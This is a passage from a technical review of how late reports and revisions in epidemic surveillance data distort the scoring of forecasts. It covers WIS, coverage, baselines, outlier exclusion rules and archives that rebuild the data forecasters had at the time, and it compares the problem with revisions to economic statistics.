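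The example exaggerates the gain in one respect, because real outcomes rarely equal the previous week's count. Suppose instead that outcomes are normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 13, which roughly matches the width of the rule's intervals. The expected WIS is then 6.0 if the first report is correct and 13.5 if it is 80. The same five faulty state-weeks now give the user of final data a 6% advantage instead of 14%. A given revision therefore distorts the comparison more when the forecasts are otherwise better.

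### Coverage and forecast horizon

In the table, the 50% interval misses the outcome when the first report is 80. The 95% interval barely contains it, because its upper end is exactly 100. If the first report had been 79, the 95% interval would have missed it too.

If outcomes vary as described above, the 95% interval contains about 95% of them when the first report is correct but only half when it is 80. For the 50% interval, the share falls from 56% to 16%. If five reports in 100 are faulty, overall coverage of the 95% interval falls only from about 95% to 92%, which an evaluator could easily mistake for slight overconfidence in every week.

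A team can protect its coverage against faulty first reports by widening its intervals. Because it cannot always tell which reports are faulty, the extra width also worsens its score in normal weeks. An analyst with final data can keep the intervals narrow, so the forecast is sharper and its median is better placed.

If the model carries the last reported value forward, an error in that value should matter less at longer horizons, because it stays at 20 admissions while ordinary forecast errors grow. Suppose their standard deviation is 26 a few weeks further ahead and the intervals are twice as wide. The expected WIS is then 12.0 after a correct first report and 16.1 after a report of 80. If five reports in 100 are faulty, the user of final data has an advantage of less than 2% at this horizon.

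A model that extrapolates the latest trend compounds the error instead. If admissions stay at 100 throughout but the last count first appears as 80, the model's median forecast is 36 admissions too low one week ahead and 67 too low four weeks ahead. Something similar happened in New Zealand, where later data raised the early counts. In late July, the epidemic appeared to be shrinking faster in real-time estimates than in end-of-season ones, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*.

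The distortion is greatest for the optional nowcast of the week that has just ended. An analyst with final data already knows the value being predicted and could get a perfect score of zero by setting all 23 quantiles to it. A retrospective test of the nowcast is meaningless unless it uses the version of the data available on the forecast date.

### The same problem in economics

Economic statistics such as national output are also revised repeatedly, and *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (Croushore, 2005) reviews how this affects forecasts. Its opening example is the US Commerce Department's index of leading indicators, which is supposed to fall before a recession. The November 1995 version of the index falls before every recession on the paper's chart. But the September 1974 version gave no sign of a recession that had begun ten months earlier. The department later revised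 both the underlying data and the way it constructed the index, so part of the index's apparent success at predicting recessions came from changes to the method made after those recessions had happened.

Croushore and Tom Stark, a colleague at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compiled a public archive of old data versions because modellers kept claiming to beat the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The modellers had used revised data that the forecasters in the survey did not have. Croushore argues that the modellers' lower error might only mean that "their data are superior because of the passage of time".

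He lists three ways in which a revision can alter a forecast. It changes the recent values that go into the model, the coefficients that the analyst estimates, and sometimes the choice of model, such as the number of past weeks it uses. For a model with one past value, the total change between an early data version *v* and a later version *w* is

$$\hat{Y}_w-\hat{Y}_v=(\hat{\mu}_w-\hat{\mu}_v)+(\hat{\phi}_w Y_w-\hat{\phi}_v Y_v)$$

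where *Y* is the last observed value, and μ and φ are the estimated constant and the multiplier on that value.

A technique that Rosanne Cole introduced in 1969 separates the effect of revised input data on a forecast from the effect of re-estimated coefficients. Suppose a model multiplies the last count of admissions by a growth factor. In the early data the count is 80 and the factor is 0.95, so the forecast is 76. Replacing only the count with its final value of 100 raises the forecast to 95. Re-estimating the factor on final data as well gives 1.05, which raises the forecast to 105. The revised count accounts for 19 of the 29 admissions by which the forecast changed, and the revised factor for the other 10. An analyst who restores the original count but keeps the factor fitted to final data therefore removes only part of the leakage.

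Fitting a real-time model to final counts can also harm its forecasts, because the model then treats the shortfall in an incomplete count as a real decline. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the remedy of fitting the model to early values from past data versions, so that the training data are as incomplete as the value from which the forecast starts.

The size of the effect varies widely. In Cole's study of US data from 1953 to 1963, errors in simple projections from preliminary data were on average 55% larger than those from revised data. A later study of a small model of the Italian economy found that data errors contributed at most 4% to the standard error of the model's one-year forecasts. Stark and Croushore found that revised data clearly improved inflation forecasts but did not clearly improve output growth forecasts over the full period.

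Revisions had almost no effect in one test of disease forecasts. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) tested a model of the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness. Training it on the values available at the time, instead of the final ones, left all four accuracy measures essentially unchanged. However, the test used final values for some off-season weeks for which no earlier version was available. The target was also a percentage, which late reports may distort less than they distort a count. The result is therefore weak evidence about hospital admissions.

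### A wrong outcome

The outcome used to score a forecast can also be an incomplete count. Suppose the first report for the target week is also 80 because some hospitals again reported late, and the true number is still 100. The next table gives the rule's WIS for each combination.

| Last value used by the rule | Scored against 100 | Scored against 80 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 80 | 10.8 | 2.0 |

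A team that correctly raises the last value from 80 to 100 scores much better than one that leaves it alone when forecasts are scored against the final count, but scoring against the first report reverses the ranking, and the correction worsens the team's WIS from 2.0 to 10.5. If first reports are usually incomplete, scoring against them rewards teams for predicting what hospitals will have reported by Wednesday rather than how many patients they will admit.

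### Which version should count as the truth

Croushore argues that the purpose of a forecast should determine which release it is scored against. A Wall Street analyst who wants to predict the next GDP announcement should be scored against the first release, since markets react to that number. Using first releases is also practical, because scores are available at once and later revisions cannot change them.

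These advantages matter less for hospital admissions, because a hospital needs beds and staff for all its patients, including those it reports late. The first release is also somewhat ambiguous, because CDC publishes preliminary counts on Wednesday and what it calls official counts on Friday.

Final data usually give planners the best estimate of how many people were admitted, because they include late reports and corrections. But they may also reflect changes in an agency's definitions, which forecasters cannot reasonably anticipate. In 1996, the US government changed how it calculated real output. Until just before the switch, forecasters were still predicting values under the old method, for which no outcomes would ever be published. Scoring real-time forecasts against the latest data can therefore make them look worse than they were.

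The "final" counts used for scoring can also have had less time for revision in some weeks than in others. nfidd's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a teaching session, scores the 2024/25 forecasts against the data as they stood on 9 July 2025. By then CDC had had more than seven months to revise the count for late November, but only days or weeks to revise the latest counts. Forecasts from the end of the season are therefore scored against less complete counts than those from the beginning.

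A fixed delay solves this problem by scoring every week against data of the same age. Economists can choose, for example, the value published four, eight or twelve quarters after the period it describes. For admissions, a delay of eight weeks would capture most revisions. It would miss some late corrections, such as the one in Delphi's *Overall takeaways* where a count took 174 days to come within 20% of its latest value. A longer delay would capture more of them, but teams would wait longer for their scores.

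The Hub has tended to use the latest available data. The original COVID-19 Forecast Hub updated its "ground truth" files every week with the latest observed values, so the score of an old forecast could change when an analyst recalculated it. CDC's instructions for the present Hub name the dataset but do not set a date when outcomes become final. The software for the hubs' evaluation dashboards, described in Ray and Krystalli's *Package 'hubPredEvalsData'*, scores forecasts against whatever outcome values a hub supplies, so the scores on a dashboard depend on which version of the data the hub chooses.

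Researchers usually allow time for revisions before they score forecasts for a paper. Ray and colleagues used the 16 May 2022 version of the data, which left at least five weeks for revisions after the last target week. *Target data*, a guide to standards for forecast hubs, recommends that hubs let users retrieve the data as they stood on past dates. An analyst can then reproduce an old score or test whether a ranking depends on the version of the data.

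For forecasts meant to help hospitals, the best compromise seems to be scoring against the data available after a fixed delay of two or three months, and giving provisional scores before then. Final data are nearly as good if the evaluator waits long enough after the last target week. Neither choice leaks information, because the outcome isn't used to make the forecast. Information does leak if the analyst also uses the final dataset for the model's inputs, which is an easy mistake because a single download contains both inputs and outcomes.

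### A distorted baseline

Relative WIS depends on the baseline's score as much as on the model's. The Hub's baseline carries the last value forward, much like the rule in the example, so its forecast takes on the full error of a bad first report.

Suppose a model has a mean WIS of 2.7. Its relative WIS is 1.08 against a baseline computed from final data (mean 2.5) and 0.93 against the real-time baseline (mean 2.915), so the choice of baseline determines whether the model seems useful or worse than a flat line. If every team forecast every place and week, the change in the baseline would multiply all relative scores by the same factor without changing their ranking. When teams skip weeks, the pairwise method compares each team with the baseline only on the weeks that team submitted, so a team that skipped the weeks with faulty data benefits less from the baseline's errors than one that forecast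 them.

An undercount can also widen the baseline's intervals until the agency corrects it. Ray and colleagues describe how the original Hub built these intervals from all past week-to-week changes in a place, counting each change once as a rise and once as a fall. If one week appears as 40 instead of 310, those changes include a false drop and, once the next week's count arrives, a false jump.

In nfidd's comparison, the CDC ensemble had a mean WIS of 41.2 and the baseline 59.7, a relative WIS of 0.69. Both had forecasts for all places in the same number of weeks, so missing forecasts do not explain the gap. Forecasts that were too low added 27.0 to the baseline's score, more than twice the 11.8 from forecasts that were too high. Incomplete last values would produce this pattern, but so would a steep rise in admissions, because the baseline forecasts a flat line.

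Two real-time forecasts can still be compared fairly, because both teams had the same data. Part of the better forecast's advantage may come from handling incomplete counts well, which is a genuine skill. A retrospective model that uses final data should not be compared with an archived real-time baseline. Recomputing the baseline on final data makes the comparison fair, but both models then have an easier task than the Hub's teams had, so the resulting relative WIS is not comparable with the Hub's published values.

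### Weights based on past scores

Some ensembles give more weight to models with better recent scores. Ray and colleagues calculated the weight of model *m* from its relative WIS over the preceding weeks:

$$w_m=\frac{\exp(-\theta\,\mathrm{rWIS}_m)}{\sum_j \exp(-\theta\,\mathrm{rWIS}_j)}$$

If θ is zero, all models count equally. A larger θ gives more weight to the models with the lowest scores. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the recent past.

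When θ is 5, two models with relative WIS values of 0.8 and 1.0 get 73% and 27% of the weight. If the first model carries incomplete counts forward and the second corrects them, the first may score better only because the outcomes are still incomplete, as in the table above. If revisions later swap the two scores, the second model should have had the 73% weight.

In the version of the ensemble tested prospectively, the weights were based on 12 weeks of past forecasts, so most of the outcomes used to set them had had time to stabilise, though the newest were the least reliable. In retrospective tests, the researchers fitted the ensemble only to data that would have been available at the time. They warn that the relative performance of models "may shift dramatically" between original and revised data, and that an ensemble trained on revised data can have a substantial advantage.

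The original Hub adopted this kind of weighting for deaths in November 2021. CDC's current ensemble is an unweighted median, so distorted past scores cannot affect it through the weights. But a median protects only against errors that a minority of models make. If most teams start from the same count of 80, the ensemble will probably be too low as well. Teams that build their own weighted ensembles before submitting are still exposed to both problems.

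### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

Large states contribute most to an average WIS, so their revisions also affect it most. If point forecasts had repeated the early counts for the week ending 15 February 2025, Georgia's shortfall of about 110 admissions would add about 22 times as much to the average as the District of Columbia's shortfall of five.

Scoring on a logarithmic scale reduces this imbalance. Evaluators usually add a small number first because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If they add 1, the errors become 0.54 for Georgia and 0.44 for the District. This removes most of Georgia's extra weight, but it also means that a large percentage revision in a small place counts almost as much as one in Georgia.

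Final data still give an advantage when forecasts are scored on the log scale. In the worked example, the rule scores 0.025 after a correct first report and 0.121 after a report of 80. If five reports in 100 are faulty, a forecaster who uses final data appears 16% better, compared with 14% on the original scale.

The difference between the two scales is much greater when only small states have faulty reports. Suppose the rule forecasts one state with 2,000 admissions, whose first report is correct, and another with 20, whose first report is 16. Final data improve the average score by only 3% on the original scale, because the large state dominates the average, but by 66% on the logarithmic scale. An evaluator who switches to logarithms to treat states more equally may therefore make leakage worse, since some of the places with the largest percentage revisions have very few admissions.

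Adding a larger number to the counts before taking logarithms reduces the influence of small counts. With 10 instead of 1, the District's error falls from 0.44 to 0.25, while Georgia's hardly changes. The scoring tool documented in hubverse's *Package {hubEvals}* lets the user choose this number. The choice is partly a judgement about how much a few admissions in a small place should matter.

Scoring forecasts on a log scale is also different from asking teams to forecast growth rates. Croushore notes that a revision that multiplies every value by the same factor changes the level of a series but not its growth. In one study of US output that he reviews, using real-time data made the variance of forecast errors four times as large for levels but changed it by only about 5% for growth rates. When a faulty version of the data halved Arizona's entire influenza history, growth rates would have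 been unaffected, but a forecast of the number of admissions would have started at half the right level, whether it was scored on the log or the natural scale. But ordinary backfill mainly affects the latest count, so it also distorts the most recent growth rate.

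## How official evaluations handled anomalous weeks

Evaluators of real-time forecasts have usually kept faulty weeks in their main scores, except for a few values that no forecast could have matched. Several repeated the comparison without outliers or revised counts, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Evaluation | Forecasts | Left out of the main comparison | Additional check | Result of the check |
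|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Deaths, April 2020 – October 2021 | 11 negative weekly counts | Removed individual outliers or revised counts | Relative WIS and ranking robust |
| Ray and colleagues | Cases and deaths, July 2020 – March 2022 | Negative weekly counts | Removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, forecast date and horizon (2.8%) | Same conclusions about ensembles |
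| Lopez and colleagues | Cases, July 2020 – December 2021 | Two negative state or territory counts and one zero | Removed 721 of 4,241 state-weeks with a revised day (17%); separately removed weeks with outliers (about 2.5%) | Essentially the same results |
| *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* | Influenza admissions, two seasons | First six submission dates of 2021/22; Virgin Islands | Measured the size of revisions | Revisions generally minimal |
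| *Flusion* | Influenza admissions, 2023/24 | CDC declined to score one week for Massachusetts | Removed 265 of 1,590 combinations of place and forecast date (17%) | Flusion still first |

### Values that no forecast could match

The original Hub rejected negative forecasts, so no team could have predicted a week in which a state's corrections pushed its count below zero. Lopez and colleagues found only two such weeks in the state and territory case data, in Missouri in April 2021 and the US Virgin Islands in October 2020. They left out both, along with a week in November 2021 for which Florida's count was zero.

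Scoring forecasts against a negative count would favour less accurate ones. If 100 people die in a week and the state also removes 150 deaths it had counted twice, the published count is −50. A forecast of 100 deaths then has an error of 150, while a forecast of zero has an error of 50.

However, many faulty counts are positive. If the state removes 90 deaths instead of 150, the count is 10. This passes the test, but the correct forecast of 100 still has an error of 90. Ray and colleagues kept such weeks in their main comparison because they found it "difficult to define objective standards for what should be omitted".

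Because influenza reporting became mandatory in February 2022, the FluSight evaluation starts with the forecasts of 21 February, two weeks after the change. This excludes six of the season's 24 submission dates. The evaluation also excludes the Virgin Islands, where admissions were few and hospitals reported irregularly.

The evaluation scored the 2022/23 forecasts against data as of 13 June 2023, three days after the last target week ended, so later corrections to the final weeks could not affect the scores or the revision statistics. For 2021/22, the gap was almost two months.

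### Three definitions of a faulty week

In their additional check, Ray and colleagues treated outliers and revisions differently. They marked outliers by eye on charts of the data, looking for negative counts and values that did not fit the local trend. In Texas, for example, they marked low death counts around holidays and during the winter storm of February 2021, as well as a slow period and the catch-up that followed in October 2021. They then removed every forecast whose target week was an outlier.

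They automatically identified large revisions, where the first and final values differed by at least 20 and the larger was at least 1.4 times the smaller. For each one, they removed the forecasts that teams had made from the faulty count in the week it appeared and the next three weeks, unless the correction had already arrived.

This difference in treatment makes sense. An uncorrected outlier stays in the final data and distorts the outcome against which forecasts are scored. If a count is corrected later, the outcome is sound, but teams made their forecasts from the wrong number. However, an uncorrected outlier is also a bad starting point for forecasts of the following weeks, and the rule keeps those forecasts. Lopez and colleagues went further by also removing the week after each outlier.

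Lopez and colleagues compared the first reports with the data as they stood on 2 April 2022 and removed any week in which at least one day's count had been revised, however small the revision. Such weeks occurred in 43 of 51 jurisdictions.

They then recalculated each team's average score with a regression that adjusted for the number of cases, the forecast horizon and the phase of the epidemic. The regression used the logarithm of the WIS, which reduces the influence of very bad scores. A stable result is therefore less surprising than it would be for a plain average, where a few such scores can decide the ranking. The exclusion seems to depend on the week being forecast. If so, forecasts that started from a faulty count stayed in the comparison if they targeted a later, unrevised week.

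The paper reports 686 outliers among 27,489 combinations of place and week, but 27,489 is exactly 51 jurisdictions × 77 weeks × 7 days, and 686 is also a multiple of seven. The researchers probably counted each week seven times, once for each day. The correct count would then be 98 of 3,927 state-weeks, still 2.5%.

*Flusion* used a simpler rule for influenza admissions. It removed all forecasts for a place and date if the latest count available to forecasters was later revised up or down by ten or more admissions.

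The next table applies the three revision rules to COVID-19 admissions from 2025, using the early and later counts given in previous sections.

| Place and week ending | Early count | Later count | Any change (Lopez) | At least 10 (Flusion) | At least 20 and 40% (Ray) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia, 15 February | 8 | 13 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| New Hampshire, 11 January | 80 | 86 | Remove | Keep | Keep |
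| California, 26 April | 494 | 528 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| California, 17 May | 359 | 473 | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Georgia, 15 February | 152 | 262 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| New Jersey, 22 March | 41 | 311 | Remove | Remove | Remove |

None of the rules is ideal for admissions. The ten-admission rule removes California's week of 26 April, although the early count was only 6% too low. It mainly removes large states and weeks near the peak, because ten admissions are a small share of a large count. Ray's rule keeps California's week of 17 May, when the early data showed a steep decline that later almost disappeared. Ray's rule seems best suited to finding reporting failures such as those in Georgia and New Jersey.

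Removing every revised week would be impractical for the current data. nfidd's comparison of the 2024/25 forecasts would have lost most of the season, because 1,125 of the 1,336 state-weeks in Delphi's review of that season changed after publication. The older case data changed less often because Johns Hopkins usually counted late reports on the day they arrived.

### Why the ranking held

Ray and colleagues found that forecasts affected by anomalies generally had a higher WIS than others. But the differences between forecasting methods were not unusually large in the anomalous weeks, so removing those weeks did not change the comparison.

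The way the WIS is calculated explains much of this when the faulty number is the outcome. Once the outcome is above a forecast's widest interval, each additional death adds one point to the score. A backlog of 2,000 old deaths therefore adds nearly 2,000 points to every team's score for that week and leaves the teams in the same order.

Relative WIS does change, because it is a ratio. Suppose a model has a mean WIS of 30 and the baseline 50, which gives a relative WIS of 0.60. If one outcome in 200 is too high by 2,000, both means rise by about 10. The ratio becomes 40/60, or 0.67, so the model's advantage looks smaller although its forecasts have not changed.

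When the last available count is faulty, the teams share a bad starting point. A model that follows recent data closely will be affected more than one that relies on longer trends or other sources, but no team can replace the bad count with the final one.

CDC also extended the influenza deadline when the admissions release was a day late in April 2024, so that every team could use the new data. The original Hub was slightly less strict about giving teams the same information. In the mortality evaluation, teams had made or updated 230 of 3,555 submissions more than 24 hours after the deadline. They said they were correcting code errors and had used only data available before the deadline.

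Arithmetic also limits how much an exclusion can change the ranking. Let *p* be the share of affected forecasts, *A* a model's mean WIS on the other forecasts and *B* its mean WIS on the affected ones. Its overall mean is

$$\bar{S} = (1-p)A + pB$$

Suppose model 1 is better on the unaffected forecasts. Removing the affected ones can change the order of the two models only if model 2 was ahead overall, which requires

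$$B_1-B_2 > \frac{1-p}{p}\,(A_2-A_1)$$

In Ray's check, *p* was 2.8%, so the multiplier (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 35. Model 2 would need an advantage on the affected forecasts about 35 times as large as its disadvantage on the rest. With Flusion's 17%, the multiplier is about 5.

Suppose one team has a mean WIS of 10 on ordinary forecasts and 60 on affected ones. Another team has a mean of 11 on ordinary forecasts but handles faulty data better, with a mean of 25 on affected ones. If 2.8% of forecasts are affected, both teams have an overall mean of 11.4. If 17% are affected, the second team has the better mean, 13.4 against 18.5. Removing the affected forecasts would put the first team ahead.

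Stable rankings are most informative when anomalous weeks affect many forecasts or the models' scores are close. Flusion led by a wide margin even after the exclusion, with a relative WIS of 0.575 compared with 0.714 for the next best model. In the mortality evaluation, the three best models were much closer, at 0.61, 0.63 and 0.64. The baseline's mean WIS was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead, so the gap between the first two models was about one point of WIS. A modest number of bad weeks could have reversed their order, so the robust ranking that Cramer and colleagues reported was not arithmetically guaranteed.

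The evidence is weaker for COVID-19 admissions. The COVID-19 evaluations in the table cover cases and deaths, and the two influenza evaluations cover seasons with smaller or less frequent revisions than 2024/25. Ray and colleagues also compared ensembles in Europe, where they found some substantial revisions, but their count of removed forecasts covers only the United States.

### The case for leaving faulty weeks out

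Reporting failures add noise to an evaluation meant to show how well models predict an epidemic. Ray and colleagues wanted forecasters to concentrate on the epidemic, not on the processes that produce outliers. A model should not rank lower because it failed to predict when a health department would find old records.

Excluding heavily revised data can also help explain why forecasts failed. Cramer and colleagues studied several waves separately and left out places where weekly deaths were later revised substantially. In some of these waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. Large data revisions are therefore an unlikely explanation, and the models probably had trouble predicting the epidemic itself.

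There is also a case for excluding forecasts when almost no usable data exist. In December 2023, the latest influenza release lacked full reporting from Massachusetts, and CDC announced that it would neither score nor publicise that week's forecasts for the state. CDC decided this before anyone knew the outcome, so the decision could not depend on which models had done well. But it also left hospitals in Massachusetts without an official forecast that week.

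### The case for keeping them

Hospitals have to plan even when the data are bad, so a forecaster who recognises a faulty count is useful to them. Excluding revised weeks from an evaluation avoids blaming teams for errors they did not cause, but it also gives them no credit for spotting faulty data.

In the first week of the 2023/24 season, *Flusion*'s developers knew that the latest influenza counts were tentative, so they made one set of forecasts with the last count and another without it, then combined them with equal weight. Washington State's count in that release was 43 admissions, which CDC later lowered to 4. The precaution was well judged, but the sensitivity analysis left out Washington's forecast for that week because the count had changed by more than ten.

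Flusion's success did not depend mainly on such precautions. From the second week, the developers used only the forecasts based on all available data, and the model did not account for past revisions. Evidently, a good influenza model could win that season without modelling reporting well. This may not hold for COVID-19 admissions in 2024/25, when revisions were more frequent.

A simple method for handling outliers does not always improve forecasts much. In the mortality evaluation, CEID-Walk was similar to the Hub's baseline but had such a method, and both models had a relative WIS of 1.00. In the 2021/22 influenza season, CEID-Walk did somewhat better than the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.93. The two models differed in other ways, so these results are only weak evidence about outlier handling alone. In the mortality evaluation, for instance, CEID-Walk's 95% intervals contained 78%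 of outcomes, compared with 88% for the baseline.

Excluding anomalous weeks can also make a cautious team look worse. A team that widens its intervals to allow for reporting failures benefits mainly in the faulty weeks. Once an evaluator removes those weeks, the intervals seem unnecessarily wide. A team that ignored the risk gets a better score and may appear well calibrated.

Excluding anomalous weeks can remove evidence relevant to comparing ensembles. Ray and colleagues found that an unweighted mean of all forecasts occasionally failed badly because a few teams had submitted extreme values, which hardly affect a median. This happened with the death forecasts made for Ohio in mid-February 2021, just after the state had added thousands of deaths from earlier dates to its count.

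Johns Hopkins moved most of Ohio's spike to earlier dates within a week, so the affected forecasts should meet Ray's criteria for removal. Removing them would then leave out one of the clearest reasons to prefer the median. The median still did better without the affected forecasts, but comparing only clean weeks would understate how much protection it offers.

### Who decides what is an outlier

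Marking outliers by eye lets an analyst use information that a formula doesn't include, such as the date of a storm or a holiday. It also makes the result depend on the analyst, since two people may agree that a zero on Thanksgiving is an outlier but disagree about whether a sudden rise in a small state is a backlog or an outbreak.

Mistaking a real surge for an outlier would be especially harmful. Ray and colleagues note that at most two forecasters correctly predicted the exponential growth in cases at the start of new waves. If an analyst removed the first weeks of a wave because they did not fit the previous trend, those forecasters would lose credit for those correct predictions.

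Conversely, Cramer and colleagues warn that an evaluation restricted to sudden changes in trend can reward models that constantly predict such changes, because it leaves out their false alarms. Removing sudden changes would instead favour models that never predict them. Both approaches select weeks based on the outcome, so even a proper score can encourage forecasts that differ from what the forecaster believes.

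An automatic rule is easier to reproduce, but its threshold is still a matter of judgement. Lopez and colleagues flagged a day only if at least two of their three methods agreed. They would have removed fewer weeks by requiring all three and more by requiring only one. As the table of 2025 admissions shows, three reasonable revision rules can also give different results for most of the same weeks.

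Evaluators can limit these problems by setting the rules before they calculate any scores and publishing the list of affected weeks. If they mark outliers by eye, two people can do so independently without seeing the forecasts. The main score should probably include as many values as possible, since users received forecasts in all those weeks. A separate score for the affected weeks would show which teams handled bad data well.

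### When the data are not shared

We can infer little from the stable rankings about a comparison in which one side had better data. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) compares AI-written models, run retrospectively for the 2024/25 season, with the forecasts the CDC ensemble issued in real time. It averages the scores over 52 jurisdictions and four forecast horizons. If a retrospective model starts from corrected counts, a reporting failure harms only the ensemble's forecast. Removing the affected weeks could then change which side scores better.

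## Rebuilding the data that forecasters had

Comparing a model run after the season with archived forecasts is fair only if the model starts from the same incomplete counts that forecasters had. In *SpatialEpiBench*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) criticise evaluating epidemic models by simply splitting a series by date, training on the earlier part and testing on the later one. If an analyst downloads the series in July and splits it at 1 January, the December counts already include the reports that arrived between January and July.

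The early counts can be hard to recover. Many sources of epidemic data keep no public or convenient record of their revisions, according to Reinhart and colleagues, so someone else has to save a copy of the data at each release.

### Version archives and "as of" queries

A version archive has one row for every value an agency published. The table uses this format for the invented counts from the earlier example of data versions.

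| Reference week | Issue date | Admissions |
|---|---|---:|
| 29 December – 4 January | 8 January | 410 |
| 29 December – 4 January | 15 January | 452 |
| 29 December – 4 January | 22 January | 460 |
| 5 – 11 January | 15 January | 430 |
| 5 – 11 January | 22 January | 481 |
| 12 – 18 January | 22 January | 425 |

An "as of" query returns the data that were available on a given day. The software discards every row issued after that day and keeps the newest remaining row for each reference week. For example, a query as of 20 January returns 452 and 430, the values issued on 15 January.

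Delphi's repository works in this way. By late 2021 it held more than 170 data series from 12 sources, available over the web or through R and Python packages. A query without an "as of" date returns the latest value for each reference week. That suits most users, but an analyst who forgets the date gets revised data. The project's site was still online on 31 May 2026, according to the MIDAS Catalog, a directory of infectious disease research resources.

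Some archives instead give each value a start date and an end date. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, uses one of these, the ALFRED archive of US economic data. The value known on day *o* is

$$y^{[o]} = x_e \quad \text{if } v_e \le o \le u_e$$

where *x* is a published value, *v* the day it appeared and *u* the last day before its replacement. In the example, the value 430 is valid from 15 to 21 January. The end date is itself information from the future, because a model that could see it on 15 January would know that a correction was coming. Ahmed therefore uses end dates only to select values and never as an input to the model.

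Choosing the right version also requires knowing exactly when each version was published. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a paper on electricity markets, describes a similar difficulty with weather forecasts. The archives keep every forecast, so researchers must pick the one that was available before an auction closed. For hospital admissions, a version saved at the weekend includes CDC's fuller Friday release, which no team had at the Hub's Wednesday deadline.

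A retrospective model could also have less information than the Hub's teams had, because Delphi's issue date is the day Delphi itself reported a value. If Delphi copied a Wednesday release on Thursday, a query for Wednesday would miss the newest count.

### A fair test, step by step

Ahmed's test protocol for economic data needs few changes for hospital admissions:

1. Choose the forecast dates, places, horizons and outcome version before calculating any scores. Reserve an earlier period for developing the model, and freeze its settings before the test period begins.
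2. For each forecast date, fetch the version that was available at the deadline. Do this for every input, including any case counts or search data.
3. Fit and tune the model using only that version and older ones.
4. Save the forecast, move to the next date and repeat.
5. Score all the saved forecasts, and those of the competitors, against the same later version. Report how many forecasts had to be left out because an outcome was missing.

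There are two sound ways to fit the model in the third step. The simpler is to use the whole dataset as it stood on the forecast date, although most of its older counts have settled and the newest have not. Ahmed instead rebuilds each training example from the data available on that example's date, which avoids this mismatch but needs a long archive of past versions of the data.

Training outcomes also need a date check. If the analyst treats a count as final eight weeks after its first publication, the training outcomes for a forecast made on Wednesday 5 March 2025 can include only counts first published by 8 January, which cover weeks ending on or before 4 January. Newer counts can still serve as inputs.

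Rerunning forecasts on revised data shows how much the revisions matter. Ahmed replaces only the values for periods that forecasters already had data for on the forecast date and changes nothing else, so any difference in the scores comes from the revised inputs. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* uses a similar check for COVID-19 cases, fitting a trend model to the final data up to the last day available in real time. Including later weeks would have made it impossible to separate the effect of revisions from that of hindsight.

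Ahmed has run the protocol only on synthetic data. Those runs confirm that the software works, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

### Real-time and final data compared

The most detailed comparison for COVID-19 is in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* by McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021). They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. The forecast dates ran from 9 June to 31 December 2020.

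Their basic model predicted each quantile from the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They refitted it for every forecast date on the latest 21 days of data from all 306 regions, which gave 6,426 training examples. Five other models each added one indicator to the basic model. Three indicators came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey on Facebook and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The researchers also tested whether the same inputs could predict "hotspots", regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week.

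In the main experiment, the models used the data available on each forecast date. Repeating the experiment with final data made the results look up to 10% better. This distortion is large compared with the models' lead over the Hub's baseline, which on real-time data was at most about 20% and shrank to about 10% at the longest horizons.

Using final data also changed the ranking of the indicators. Two of the claims indicators measure the percentage of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, but use data from different companies. With final data, they performed almost equally well, and both clearly improved on the basic model. With real-time data, the Change Healthcare indicator brought almost no improvement in the case forecasts because its early values were less reliable, while the other indicator, which had milder revisions, remained one of the best. A health department that relied on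 the final-data test could therefore have chosen the Change Healthcare indicator and seen almost no improvement in its case forecasts.

The Change Healthcare model did better when McDonald and colleagues averaged the scores with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very bad forecasts. This also suggests that the model's problem was occasional large errors from unstable recent values.

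The 10% figure does not apply directly to hospital admissions. Claims data undergo heavy but fairly regular revisions, and the researchers did not try to correct for them with a nowcast, which might have recovered part of the loss. Johns Hopkins case counts, which were both an input and the outcome, had more erratic revisions that are harder to anticipate.

### Two choices in studies of admissions

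O'Dea and Drake (2022) tested whether GISST, their new model for COVID-19 cases, admissions and deaths, could match the Hub's forecasts for California. For each forecast, they used the case, death and admissions data as they stood on the submission deadline, a Monday between 29 June 2020 and 26 April 2021. They scored the forecasts against a much later version of the data.

The model also used Google's reports on how much time people spent at home. O'Dea and Drake recovered old copies of Google's file from the Internet Archive. They used the last copy saved before 00:00 UTC on the forecast date, 22 to 23 hours before the Hub's deadline. Google did not revise these data, but the data always ended a few days before the forecast date, and the old copies reproduce that gap.

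Old versions of the data still contain the reporting artefacts that forecasters faced. Hospital admissions in California seemed to rise in summer 2020 because more hospitals had begun to report. The researchers treated a day as missing if the number of hospitals reporting was less than 90% of the latest number, a correction that a forecasting team could have made at the time.

The model consistently beat a simple baseline. It came close to the Hub's ensemble, sometimes beat it, and did especially well on admissions. The comparison is meaningful because the model had the same incomplete counts as the Hub's teams. But it covers only the largest state, so the results may not apply to places with small and heavily revised counts.

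In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether case reports improve forecasts of daily admissions in California and Massachusetts. They deliberately used final data, downloaded on 26 July 2022, for all their models in order to study an "idealized setting" with no revisions. Each Monday's forecast could also use one to three days of data that would not yet have been published.

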